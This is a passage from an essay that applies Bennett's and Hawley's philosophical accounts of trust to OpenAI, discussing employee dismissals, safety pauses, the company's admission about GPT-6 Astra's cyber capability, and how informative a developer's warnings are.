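Bennett replies that an organisation can be trusted if it can make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons. Companies make commitments whenever they sign contracts, and these can outlast the staff who made them. Someone might also trust everyone who works for an organisation and still expect its bureaucracy to stop them from doing what they intend. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack is an example, because even if every employee had been honest, that would not have been enough to prevent it.

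In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, which led to a dispute over whether the company responds to reasons from outside. Two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The public can't yet tell who is right, but if the two employees are, other staff may tell evaluators less.

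Bennett also shows how to depend less on a company's word. Someone worried that a factory is polluting her town's water can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it gives the regulator, or have the water tested. Similarly, people who use AI can accept a developer's announcement, read an evaluator's report, or test the model themselves. They need to trust the developer most when they have only its announcement.

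Hawley and Bennett disagree about motives. For Hawley, a person who keeps her commitments is trustworthy whatever her reasons. Bennett thinks that someone who trusts also expects the other party to act because of the commitment. He imagines a friend who forgets her promise to meet him at the pub but turns up because she also promised to meet someone else there. Her arrival fulfils her promise to him but is no evidence that she keeps her promises to him. OpenAI's pauses raise a similar question because they followed embarrassing incidents. If the company paused mainly for fear of bad publicity, it may be less careful about problems that nobody outside would notice.

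### "We cannot rule this out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. This admission is a reason to worry more about the model, but it is also some evidence that the company is honest, since OpenAI wanted to sell Astra and so had a reason to play down the danger.

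How much people can learn from a developer's admission depends on how often the developer makes one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in ten has a certain dangerous ability. A candid developer says it can't rule the danger out for 80 per cent of the models that have the ability and 10 per cent of those that don't. After such a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10 to about 47 per cent. Without a warning, it falls to about 2 per cent. If a developer attaches the same warning to every model, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Its warnings are all true, but they don't help anyone decide which model to avoid, which is the vice of over-caution that Hawley describes.

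What OpenAI did after the admission also matters. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classed the model as critical and said that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities. It began releasing a more restricted version two days later. Users may think that was too soon, but the admission did change how the company handled the model. If OpenAI had released the same version to the same people on the date it had originally planned, the admission would have been little more than a disclaimer.

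An honest admission can also show that an earlier promise was careless. If the developer of the inbox agent had advertised the agent as safe to leave alone for a month and later admitted that it could not rule out serious mistakes, customers should trust the developer's advertising less, even though the admission was true. If the developer had said this from the start, a customer harmed by such a mistake could not complain that the company had deceived her, though she might still complain that it had been careless.
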